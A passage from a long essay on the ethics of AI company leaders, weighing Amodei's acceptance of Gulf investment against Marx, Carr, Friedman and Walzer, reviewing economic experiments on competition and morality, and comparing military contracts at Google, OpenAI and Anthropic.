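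Amodei's defence answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't settle whether taking the money was right, because some acts do harm whether or not there is a rule against them. Suppose Ana, the baker, campaigns for a ban on smoky ovens, loses, and keeps her own smoky oven because the supermarket has kept its. She is consistent about the ban, but her smoke still blows into the flats upstairs. To defend the smoke, she needs a different argument, perhaps that the street is better off with her in business. Likewise, if a stake in Anthropic gives an authoritarian government some leverage over a powerful technology, it does so whether or not Gulf data centres are banned.

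Amodei also made refusal look harder than it was by arguing against a principle hardly anyone holds, "No bad person should ever benefit from our success." He was right that a business would find this difficult to follow, since no company can vet everyone who profits from it. But his own warnings suggest a narrower principle, that a company which expects AI to bring military dominance should not sell part of itself to authoritarian states. Anthropic could have followed that principle and still raised money from most of the world's investors.

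Without Gulf money, Anthropic would have raised less, and Amodei claimed that this would make the frontier harder to reach. As with OpenAI, this shows what Anthropic needed in order to lead, but a separate argument is needed to show that leading serves the mission. It is also unclear how much Anthropic needed Gulf money in particular. Qatar's fund was one of many investors in the September round and did not lead it. Anthropic later raised far more from the stock market than it had in that round, although Amodei could not have counted on this in July 2025.

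### Realism as description

Descriptive realism about business is the view that firms and their leaders predictably follow profit and power, whatever they profess. Its most famous statement is in the 1867 preface to the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx says he will treat capitalists and landlords only as "the personifications of economic categories". He adds that his approach, which treats economic history rather like natural history, is less able than any other to make an individual "responsible for relations whose creature he socially remains".

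In his chapter on the working day, he argues that how long children work in factories does not depend on the good or ill will of individual owners, because competition subjects each of them to "external coercive laws". His evidence includes a petition from early 1863, in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's hours. The potters deplored the evils of child labour but wrote that they could not prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers".

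A voluntary agreement in Blackburn had turned out much as the potters would have predicted. When cotton became expensive, the town's mill owners agreed to cut working hours until late 1871. According to Marx, the richer firms used the fall in production to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a legal nine-hour day and offered to help pay for it.

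In both the potters' petition and Amodei's memo, people who regretted what they were doing said they could stop only if the law stopped everyone. On Marx's account, Amodei's character explains very little. Anyone else running a company that has to buy computing power on that scale would make a similar decision, perhaps with less regret, so the useful response is to change the rules.

It is less clear that Marx thought nobody was to blame. He denied that a capitalist is responsible for the *relations* he works under, but that does not mean the capitalist is responsible for nothing he does within them. Marx also said he dealt with people only so far as they embody economic categories, which leaves room for someone else to judge them as people. He did not keep to a naturalist's tone either, and mocked individual manufacturers by name for the excuses they gave for working children through the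 night.

Competition also left Amodei some choice. Anthropic did not offer to build data centres in the Gulf, although he believed its competitors were willing to. He thought it could refuse and remain competitive. He could also decide how much investment to take, from whom and on what terms, just as a potter who could not afford to end child labour could still decide whether to give the children a proper dinner break.

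The American sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several large US corporations in the early 1980s and published the results as *Moral Mazes* in 1988. He found that managers learned to set aside the morality they lived by at home. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Bosses took credit for their subordinates' work but left the details to them, so those at the top often did not know what was going wrong, and could say so. Jackall also describes an executive he calls Brady, who lost his job after he discovered and reported that his superiors were manipulating the accounts. Other managers who heard the story thought Brady had been foolish.

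Jackall was describing what managers believe about right and wrong at work, not endorsing it. His findings also fit hired managers better than founders. A founder such as Amodei has no boss, and his authority lets him do things that a career executive would not risk. But he depends on information from people who do have bosses to please. Once he has told the whole company that an investment is "the right one overall", an employee who disagrees may keep quiet, and he may take the silence for agreement. At least one person at Anthropic did leak the memo, though nobody has said why.

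### The argument that AI firms are ordinary profit maximisers

In 2024 some writers on AI policy applied descriptive realism to the whole industry. They argued that only companies which maximise profit can stay at the frontier, because the investors and cloud providers who pay for computing power will otherwise take their money elsewhere. On this view, a safety-minded founder has to act like any other businessman. They also argued that unusual corporate structures survive only until they get in the way, that a company can discard its safety policy when it becomes inconvenient, and that its policy staff are lobbyists. They concluded that people who worry about AI should rely less on companies' internal rules and more on legislation.

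They also thought it was a mistake to blame OpenAI's turn to profit on Altman's character, as if he were uniquely deceitful or Machiavellian. In their view, the real surprise of November 2023 was how little power the nonprofit board had compared with Microsoft, and anyone who understood that could have predicted the outcome.

Much of what has happened since fits their argument. OpenAI removed its cap on profits, and Anthropic took Gulf money and withdrew its promise to pause. Even Amodei's campaign against Gulf data centres fits, because a ban would have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. A cynic could have predicted his position without knowing his beliefs, though that does not show he was insincere.

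One critic, who was working to strengthen companies' self-regulation, replied that the argument was too strong. OpenAI had raised billions of dollars while its profits were capped, which should have been impossible if investors would fund only companies that pursued profit without compromise. Large companies in other industries also keep expensive voluntary promises, out of habit, to protect their reputation or because their managers believe in them. A company that drops a public promise risks looking dishonest to regulators and staff, and may risk lawsuits. The end of OpenAI's cap has weakened this reply, but some AI companies have turned down military business, and Anthropic held back new models in November 2026 while its competitors carried on. It is easier to defend the claim that firms usually follow profit, and follow it more closely as they need more capital, than the claim that they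 always maximise it.

The point about Altman is good advice on remedies, since replacing him with a more candid chief executive would have left Microsoft and the staff with the same power over the board. But it has no bearing on whether he deceived the directors, as they believed. He could be at fault without being uniquely deceitful, just as each mill owner in Lancashire who breaks the factory laws is at fault even if they all do it and inspectors learn something about the cotton trade as a result.

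### From prediction to blame

Descriptive realism cannot settle whether a leader did wrong, because a description of how people behave contains no standard for judging them. Police can predict roughly how many people will drive drunk on New Year's Eve, but nobody thinks the forecast excuses those drivers.

The forecast about AI firms does not usually imply that their leaders have no choice, though someone might think it differs in this way. Suppose ten companies are competing and Gulf funds offer money to all of them. Four refuse and fall behind, while the six that accept stay at the frontier. An observer could truthfully report that only companies that take Gulf money stay at the frontier, even though all ten leaders were free to refuse it. The pattern arises because the companies that refuse fall behind, which is compatible with every leader having chosen freely.

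Descriptive realism can still supply facts for an excuse. If nearly everyone in Amodei's position would have taken the money, outsiders should be slower to conclude that he is unusually greedy or weak. If refusing would have ruined the company and put thousands of people out of work, it would be harsh to blame him much for giving in. But these facts concern how much pressure he was under, and establishing them takes evidence about his case, not just a general law about business.

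### Realism as a separate set of rules

Normative realism goes further and holds that business has moral rules of its own. Similarly, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands* observe that some political realists seem to propose a different morality for politics rather than none, and connect this with the idea that particular roles carry particular duties.

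Albert Carr, an American writer on business, gave the best-known version for commerce in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1968. He compared business to poker, where a good player conceals his strength and bluffs even his friends out of a winning hand, and nobody thinks worse of him or of the game. Carr wrote that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion", in a passage that Lee reproduces in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*.

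A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's empirical claims from his normative ones. Carr thought that normal business practice breaks ordinary moral rules such as telling the whole truth, that most businesspeople accept this, and that anyone who refuses to join in suffers for it. A survey could test these claims. He also thought that the practices are legitimate and that businesspeople ought to act this way, which no survey could establish, so he needs the comparison with poker to get from the empirical claims to the normative ones.

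Bluffing is acceptable in poker because all the players know the rules, chose to play and can lose only what they bet. Negotiations between a startup and an investor are somewhat similar. If Amodei had hinted to Qatar's fund that other investors were keener than they were, Carr would have seen nothing wrong with it, and many people would agree. But the people with most to lose from Anthropic's decision take no part in the negotiations. If Amodei is right that AI could help authoritarian governments dominate others, the people at risk include some who have never heard of Anthropic.

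Carr would presumably say that Amodei did nothing wrong in the memo, since he broke no rule that other AI companies observe. A follower of Carr could also treat Amodei's earlier statements about democracy as permissible bluffs, useful for winning over idealistic engineers and American officials. Amodei could hardly welcome this defence, because Anthropic asks governments to believe its warnings and its reports on the risks of its models, and nobody should rely on these if the company is entitled to bluff.

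In Carr's account, businesspeople leave ordinary ethics behind when they go to the office. The economist Milton Friedman, though easily mistaken for an ally of Carr, expects managers to keep at least the customary part of those ethics. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) ridicules businessmen who spoke "eloquently" about their social responsibilities, and holds that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits. But it also requires managers to keep to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", a limit that *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019) cites.

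Friedman's reasoning also starts from the ordinary moral idea that an executive works for the owners and should not spend their money on causes they did not choose. This idea can also count against pursuing profit. Friedman allowed that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, is somewhere between a hospital and an ordinary company, and its investors knew that when they bought shares. A manager who ignored its public purpose to make more money would be letting down his employers in the way Friedman complained about.

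Under Friedman's test, the verdict on the memo therefore depends on whether the deal served the purpose in Anthropic's charter, the "long-term benefit of humanity". The investments were apparently legal, and custom does not clearly forbid them, since Western companies of all kinds take Gulf money. Amodei believed the deal served that purpose, but under the test he must keep asking whether it does. Quoting "the business of business is profit" therefore does not defend him, because the slogan does not fit his company.

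### Dirty hands

In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers to learn "how not to be good", because they have to compete with many people who are not good. He wrote in his *Discourses* that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Many readers take him to mean that a good end makes cruel means right.

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, thinks Machiavelli did not believe that good results make cruelty and deceit right. Machiavelli says a ruler must learn how not to be good, but if good results made these acts right, the ruler would only have to learn a more complicated way of being good. Machiavelli also keeps calling the acts bad even while he recommends them. *Learning how not to be good*, a later paper, questions whether the usual account of dirty hands, in which someone is trapped in a tragic situation with no innocent way out, captures all that Machiavelli meant. Walzer's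 own argument can stand even if his reading of Machiavelli is wrong.

Walzer, an American political theorist, imagines a decent candidate who ought to win an election but can win only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal, and that he will be guilty of a wrong by doing so. People who understand the stakes want the deal made, and they want this candidate to be the one who makes it because he has scruples about it.

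Many philosophers would call this a contradiction. They would say that if the deal was the best thing to do, it was right, and the candidate may feel bad but has nothing to be guilty about. On this view, moral rules are guidelines that sum up what usually works best, and a person who breaks one for a good enough reason has done nothing wrong. Some add that guilt is still useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer answers that someone who became convinced that he had done nothing wrong, and that his guilt was only a useful habit, would tend to stop feeling guilty.

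His example is a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the blanks spare the soldiers, who have done nothing wrong, some needless distress. But suppose one soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some very strong reason. If the blanks comfort him, he cannot have taken his belief seriously. His guilt depends on what he agreed to do to the prisoner, so not knowing whose bullet was fatal doesn't change it. In Walzer's terms, a person can override a moral rule, but the rule still stands, and whoever is wronged by overriding it still has a complaint.

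Dirty hands differ from ordinary justification because someone is left with a complaint. An owner who sells a loss-making shop to save the others makes a hard choice, but if it was right, he owes nobody an apology. The candidate, by contrast, has cheated the honest builders who might have won those contracts and let down the supporters who backed him as "a man who won't make such deals". Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reason may still have a duty to make reparations.

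Walzer singles out politicians from other people who "hustle, lie, intrigue" because they claim to act on everyone's behalf, rule over others and use violence. Most businesspeople do none of these things. Leaders of AI companies don't rule or use force, but Amodei does claim to act for other people. He says that he is building a dangerous technology because humanity will be safer if careful people build it. He is therefore claiming to take risks on the public's behalf, although unlike Walzer's candidate he has not asked the public to vote on it.

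Each of the candidate's reasons for hesitating has a counterpart at Anthropic. His supporters trusted him to refuse such deals, as some of Anthropic's staff and admirers trusted Amodei. The candidate wonders whether he wants the deal for the campaign or for himself, and Amodei owned a large stake in the company that the money would help. The candidate also fears that a deal now will limit his choices later, which is what Amodei meant by soft power.

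The memo combines an excuse with a justification, as does Hamlet's "I must be cruel only to be kind", which Walzer quotes. Amodei offers an excuse, asking for less blame, when he writes that Anthropic is "stuck with" a race it tried to prevent, but he also justifies the decision as right overall, which denies that there is anything to blame him for. Walzer's leader can say both because he accepts that the act was wrong even though it was the best available.

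Amodei stopped short of that. He called the enrichment of dictators "a real downside" and said he was not thrilled about it. But a downside is something to weigh against the benefits, and a person who weighs it correctly has done nothing wrong. So if Walzer's account applies, Amodei was more honest in the memo than if he had denied the problem, but he still admitted too little. Walzer writes that someone who was a politician and nothing else would pretend that his hands "were clean". Amodei did not pretend that to his staff, although he was writing in private and had only contempt for the outsiders who might object.

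Whether Walzer's account applies depends on whether the investment wronged anyone, which is less clear than with a corrupt contract. The Gulf funds were already very rich, and a profitable stake in Anthropic would add little to their rulers' power over their own citizens. A more plausible wrong is the one Amodei himself feared, that governments that don't answer to voters would gain some influence over a powerful technology. If the limits hold, this wrong may be small. Employees who relied on his earlier stance also have a complaint, but a modest one, since he never promised to refuse all money from the Gulf.

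Regret alone would not meet these complaints. Walzer is wary of the leader who does terrible things and tells everyone how much he suffers for them, because such a man "himself fixes the price he pays". He prefers the idea, taken from Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins, that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reason should accept a fitting penalty. No court imposes such a penalty on politicians with dirty hands or on chief executives, but Amodei could have imposed something like it on Anthropic. The company could have published the terms of each Gulf investment, capped the share that state funds may hold, or given some of the gain to groups that defend people against surveillance by those same governments. Any of these would have required some sacrifice from the company and given outsiders better evidence than Amodei's feelings that it still took its objections seriously.

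Machiavelli praises leaders who succeed by doing wrong, and he does not excuse those who do wrong and fail, however good their intentions. By his standard, the decision would look worst if Anthropic accepted Gulf investment, lost its reputation for principle and fell behind anyway. By late 2026 that had not happened, and the company had become one of the most valuable in the world. A Machiavellian would therefore count the decision a success so far. Walzer would answer that if the decision was wrong, its success does not undo the wrong, even if people forget it.

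### Low expectations can be self-fulfilling

Even as a prediction, realism can do harm if people act on it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), before most of the events described here, when Askell, who later joined Anthropic, was at OpenAI. To study a bad case, they analyse AI companies as though the companies cared only about profit. They say they do not find this assumption plausible, because companies consist of people who care what their products do to others, and they warn that "treating companies as profit-driven entities can be self-fulfilling".

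In an invented example, two AI companies are each deciding whether to take money from an authoritarian state. Both would prefer that neither did, but neither wants to be the only one to refuse. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice.

| The company's choice | If the other refuses | If the other takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 2 |
| Take the money | 8 | 5 |

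If a company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will refuse the money, refusing is worth 7.6 to it on average (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) and taking the money is worth 7.1 (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5), so it refuses. At 50 per cent, refusing is worth 6 and taking the money 6.5, so it takes the money. The two options are worth the same at 60 per cent. If enough commentators persuade both companies that AI firms always take the money, each will expect the other to take it, and both will. The commentators' claim will then have come true, although the same two companies would both have refused if they had trusted each other more.

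If the 8 becomes 12, a company gains most by taking the money while its competitor holds back. Taking the money is then better whatever the competitor does, and no amount of trust will help. Askell and colleagues allow for this, since their conditions for cooperation include, besides high trust, small gains from exploiting others' restraint and small losses from showing restraint alone.

Amodei evidently thought the Gulf was the second kind of case. He wrote in his memo that companies "gain a lot of advantage" from closer deals there, and he wanted an authority to forbid them. If he was right, the companies would have raced whether commentators were cynical or kind. But he was relying on a guess about his competitors, whose median position, he wrote, "appears to be" that training in the Gulf is fine. Each of them could make the same guess about the rest. Once the memo leaked, they could also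 read that Anthropic, the company most likely to refuse Gulf investment, had decided to accept it.

Low expectations can also affect companies through people other than their competitors. If engineers assume that every AI company is the same, the scrupulous ones have no reason to accept less money to work at a better one, and that company loses a hiring advantage it had earned. If journalists treat each broken commitment as normal, companies have less to lose by breaking the next one.

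Those who called for AI firms to be treated as profit maximisers had a reasonable worry that trusting the firms' good intentions would make legislators complacent. Legislators can write laws on the assumption that companies will do whatever is most profitable and still blame a company that does wrong. A bank similarly designs its vault on the assumption that someone will try to rob it, but still blames the robber.

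### Judging leaders by the standards they advertised

An ordinary company that took Gulf money would have attracted little notice. Anthropic's leaders sometimes seem to be judged more harshly because they set a higher standard, which can look unfair. But Anthropic recruited researchers who might have gone elsewhere, and attracted investors and sympathetic officials, partly by presenting itself as the company that would be careful even when care was expensive. Having used the higher standard to win those advantages, Amodei cannot fairly ask people to judge him by the lower one when the higher one becomes hard to meet. Ana could not answer the shelter's complaint by pointing out that bakers are in business to make money, because she had put a sign in her window telling customers that she was different.

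This reply holds leaders only to what they said. That standard counts heavily against Anthropic on its promise to pause, which was specific and public. It counts less against the company on Gulf investment, because Amodei's clearest objections were to data centres and chips, and his more general statements about democracies left room for argument about passive investors. It is fairer to say that in July 2025 he weakened a position others had reason to think he held, and explained why only to his staff. Saying that he broke a promise overstates what he had promised.

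The reply should not excuse less idealistic companies either. By Amodei's own account of the danger, a company that helps build a giant AI data centre in the Emirates strengthens an authoritarian government more than one that sells it some shares. If he is right, the first company has done more harm, even if it never claimed to be better than its competitors and so is not hypocritical. Nobody should prefer it for having promised less.

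Amodei also set a standard for Anthropic's future conduct when he told his staff that the company would "hold firm" if Gulf investors asked for more than a financial return. Outsiders could easily see a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but would find it much harder to detect a softer line on chip exports or a criticism of a Gulf government that Anthropic never published. If the company does give way, Amodei will have trouble claiming that the pressure surprised him, since he described it in writing before he took the money.

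## Experiments on markets and moral behaviour: how much does competition explain?

In his memo, Amodei blamed competition for conduct he said he regretted, and the Staffordshire potters did the same in their petition. Economists have run experiments to test whether competition makes people behave worse. The results bear on how much of a leader's conduct competition can explain, and we need to know that before we can ask whether competition also excuses the conduct.

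### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0 per cent accepted €10 to have a healthy young mouse killed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, another 72 people bargained in pairs of one seller and one buyer. If a pair agreed on how to split €20, the mouse died and both kept their shares. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers (72.2 per cent) were willing to take €10 or less.

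Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They found only small differences when people made similar decisions about morally neutral goods. In every setting, some participants held out. In passages quoted on the personal web page *Markets Tempt*, they report that 22.2 per cent of traders in pairs never made a deal, and that 27.1 per cent of people choosing alone from a list of prices refused even €50.

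Even taken at face value, the result explains only part of what the sellers did. If the market made nobody kinder, about 46 in every 100 sellers would have taken the money anyway, and another 26 took it because they were in a market. The market therefore explains the behaviour of little more than a third of the sellers who took the money (26 out of 72). Nobody can tell which sellers those were, and perhaps the sellers themselves can't either.

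Within three months, Breyer and Weimann (2013) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the conclusion was unfounded and that the results supported the opposite view. A later experiment revealed a more specific problem.

### One chance or ten

People who decided alone had one chance to take the money, while sellers had ten, and a seller who took it even once counted as having given in. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of market bargaining from that of repeated chances. In Zurich, 404 students chose between up to 20 Swiss francs, which they might have to share, and a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs, for either one round or ten. The table gives the share of students who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

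| | One round | Ten rounds, by each student's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each student's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original gap between a single decision alone (41.2 per cent) and ten rounds in a market (74.5 per cent). But when they compared people who had the same number of rounds, the market made no significant difference.

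Repeating the decision gave the students more opportunities to lapse but did not steadily worsen their behaviour, which was on average about the same in the last round as in the first. Of the 98 students who decided alone ten times, 57 changed their price at least once. The share of these 57 who would have given up the donation for 10 francs or less was 42.1 per cent judged by each student's best round and 89.5 per cent judged by the worst. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that behaving well in one round may have made people feel entitled to behave worse in another.

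This may be more relevant to mission drift than the original claim about markets. At every funding round and major release, an AI company has to decide whether to keep its promises. A student who took the money in round four could still choose the donation in round five, but a company may be unable to undo a single lapse. For example, OpenAI could not easily restore its cap on profits now that investors hold uncapped shares.

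### When someone else will probably do it

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the idea behind the replaceability argument. They put people in groups of eight and assigned each group eight mice. Each person chose whether to take €10 without knowing what the others chose, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. According to an earlier version of the paper (Falk and Szech, 2017), 58.6 per cent of the 128 people in groups took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of 124 people deciding alone, who were apparently the same 124 as in the 2013 experiment. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the mice died.

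A member of such a group had little chance of saving anything. If each of the other seven refused with a probability of 54 per cent, as people did when deciding alone, all seven would refuse only about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.54 to the seventh power). Refusing €10 would then save a tenth of a mouse on average. People responded to the odds as they perceived them. Of the seventeen participants who guessed that nobody else in their group had taken the money, only one took it. But about 18 per cent of those who thought they had no chance of affecting the outcome still refused. They seem to have cared whether they took part in the killing, whatever the others did.

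The researchers repeated the experiment with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 per cent of people kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups. When group members chose one after another, 72.1 per cent kept it, and once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too. In a surprise second round, people in groups became more selfish, while people deciding alone hardly changed. Repetition therefore does not always make people behave worse, but it may have a stronger effect when they have just seen others act selfishly.

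A market can make traders even easier to replace. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman had five buyers and five sellers trade, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only once, 16 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. That rose to 83 per cent when any trader could supply or buy everything on offer, and the others could therefore easily replace anyone who held back. Yet participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in both markets, so they had mostly kept their standards but stopped acting on them.

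Findings differ somewhat on whether a clear moral rule stops people from using the excuse that someone else would do it. Bartling and Özdemir's *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) reports results consistent with a clear social norm limiting use of this excuse. But in the vaccine market, people used it even though most of them thought the conduct was wrong.

The comparison with AI companies holds for only some of their decisions. If Anthropic declines to build a dangerous model, a competitor may well build one, much as another trader would have cancelled the donation. But no competitor could have withdrawn Anthropic's promise to pause or removed OpenAI's cap on profits, so the leaders who made those decisions cannot say that someone else would have made them anyway.

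### Forty-five experiments at once

Much of this disagreement may come from differences in experimental design. A mouse auction and a vaccine market are both meant to show how competition affects moral behaviour, but they differ in dozens of details. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design their own online experiments on the question, and ran 45 of them on 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

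Competition made people behave slightly worse overall. With the analysis standardised across teams, the pooled effect was −0.086 on Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect. The gap in the original mouse experiment was roughly seven times as large.

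The results also varied widely. In the standardised analysis, seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two gave such evidence that it made them behave better, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs by much more than the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. This variation is a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, including the one with the mice.

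Competition could also affect winners and losers differently, which an average would not show. One of the 45 teams, writing in The Conversation (2023), reported that the losers of its number-guessing contest became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while the winners did not change. This came from an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet replicated. If the finding is right, competition corrupts mainly those who are falling behind. That would fit OpenAI in 2018, when it faced a much richer Google, better than Anthropic in early 2026, when it was growing fast.

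### Who makes the trade-offs

The experiments had participants make choices, whereas Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, asked people who work on AI about choices in their field. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023 with a total of 44 people, whom they found through LinkedIn events about AI. The group included managers, data scientists, researchers and a salesperson, and half lived in the United States.

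Some interviewees denied that AI involved any trade-offs between goals they valued. One said that an unethical model would be hard to sell, so doing right and making money did not conflict. Those who did see trade-offs "consistently attributed responsibility" for them to other people and other institutions. A man in a senior AI policy position said that his role was to set out competing aims for others to choose between. However, one interviewee had persuaded his company to turn down a government project to automate decisions about university scholarships, and another told fellow developers not to blame their data for biased results.

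The interviews show how some people in the field talk about responsibility, but not how common the attitude is, because the sample was small and made up of volunteers who were active on LinkedIn. Few of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, and the last interviews took place months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthis and colleagues did not observe anyone at work and say their method cannot support strong claims about causes, so the interviews are not evidence that commercial pressure produced the attitude. Some interviewees may also have been right, since an analyst who reports to a manager often doesn't make the final choice. But if the manager says the same about the directors, and the directors about the market, the problem of many hands arises even in a company with a clear chain of command.

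### What an average implies for blame

A large effect does not establish an excuse, nor does a small one rule it out, because the size of an effect measures how far a situation influences people, not whether they could have refused. People can be strongly influenced and still be quite able to refuse. A half-price sale may double the number of people who buy a coat, which is a very large effect, but the shop has not forced anybody to buy one.

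A small average effect is compatible with severe pressure on a few people. The average of 45 mild online contests is weak evidence about a founder who will run out of money in a month, but it does count against the claim that competition corrupts almost everyone who faces it. A leader who cites competition as an excuse therefore needs evidence about his own circumstances.

The experiments seem to offer leaders another defence, that most people would have done the same. This can reduce blame. If most decent people fail at something, it is probably hard, and it is unfair to blame someone severely for failing at something very hard. Doing what most people would have done is also weaker evidence of an unusually bad character.

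But an act can be common without being hard to avoid. Suppose Ana, the baker, gives a customer €10 too much in change. Even if most customers would keep it, that would show only that they wanted the money, not that returning it was difficult. Most people would also reveal a secret under torture, but they would do so because hardly anyone could bear the pain. That pain excuses a prisoner who talks, and it would excuse him even if he were the only person ever tortured.

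An act is not acceptable just because most people would do it. Bartling and colleagues asked a separate group of 62 students how most people would rate taking 20 francs instead of letting the leprosy donation go ahead, and 61 expected disapproval. Yet most students in the ten-round experiments were willing to take the money at least once. If most people would do something that is widely condemned, a person who says that anyone would have done it is admitting the wrong and asking for leniency. Leniency may be fair, especially from critics who suspect that they would have done the same, but the people harmed still have grounds for complaint.

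### From students to founders

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, deciding alone about small sums. The vaccine traders had 14 seconds to respond to each offer. Founders of AI companies have months to decide, and they have lawyers and colleagues who can object. They have also made public promises, which the participants had not. These differences make it harder to excuse a founder than a student who behaved the same way.

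The difference in the sums involved is harder to allow for, since Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI came to be worth billions of times what a participant could gain. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, some people cooperated when it cost them relatively little and stopped when it cost more. A founder might likewise make a promise when keeping it costs little and abandon it once it becomes expensive. But the experiment compared only sums that researchers could afford to pay, so it is a poor guide to how people behave when they could gain a billion dollars.

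Even if larger rewards change behaviour more, they do not necessarily excuse it more. An official who takes a large bribe is easier to understand than one who takes a small bribe, but he is no less guilty. A large threatened loss can be an excuse, because it can make refusing too much to ask. Founders who plead competition usually appeal to such a loss, saying that their company would otherwise fall behind or close. The experiments hardly test this plea, because participants who refused the money gave up only a few euros and no business was at stake. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* reports the economist Andrei Shleifer's argument that firms in competitive markets adopt unethical practices to cut costs and survive. His argument is close to descriptive realism about business, and it could be true even if competition had no effect on anybody's morals in a laboratory.

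Unlike the participants, founders also design the conditions under which other people choose. In their 2017 version of the group experiment, Falk and Szech advise organisations to make individuals responsible for a decision rather than leave it to a group in which the support of the worst member is enough for the immoral choice. An AI company could follow this advice by requiring a named executive to approve each release and allowing any one of several safety reviewers to stop it. A founder who leaves releases to a committee in which no member feels that their vote decides the outcome is partly responsible for what the committee does, even if each member behaves as most people would.

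## Military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: different answers to similar pressure

Comparing AI companies that faced similar demands helps test whether the head of one could have refused a particular demand, which laboratory experiments cannot show. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to decide what the US military may do with their technology, and they have reached different decisions.

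### DeepMind's conditions and Project Maven

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders set conditions. Demis Hassabis later told the journalist Steven Levy that Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never announced its members. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence before Google turned them down.

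The rest of Google had made no such promise. In 2017 Google took a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Many employees found out only in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

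Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was less than the staff had asked for, since Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Still, the principles seem to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

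The protesters had asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and on Maven they succeeded. The project continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so anyone who told the protesters that somebody else would do the work was right.

### Google drops the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of things it would not do from its AI principles, and did not replace it. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They thought that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under the new principles, Google promises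 human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the total, had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking its leaders to end military contracts, according to *TIME*. They were worried about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google did not give way this time, and a month before the letter it had dismissed about 50 workers over sit-in protests against Nimbus.

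In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. According to Scientific American, Google, OpenAI and xAI later agreed to loosen their safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but Anthropic did not go as far.

### Anthropic's two refusals

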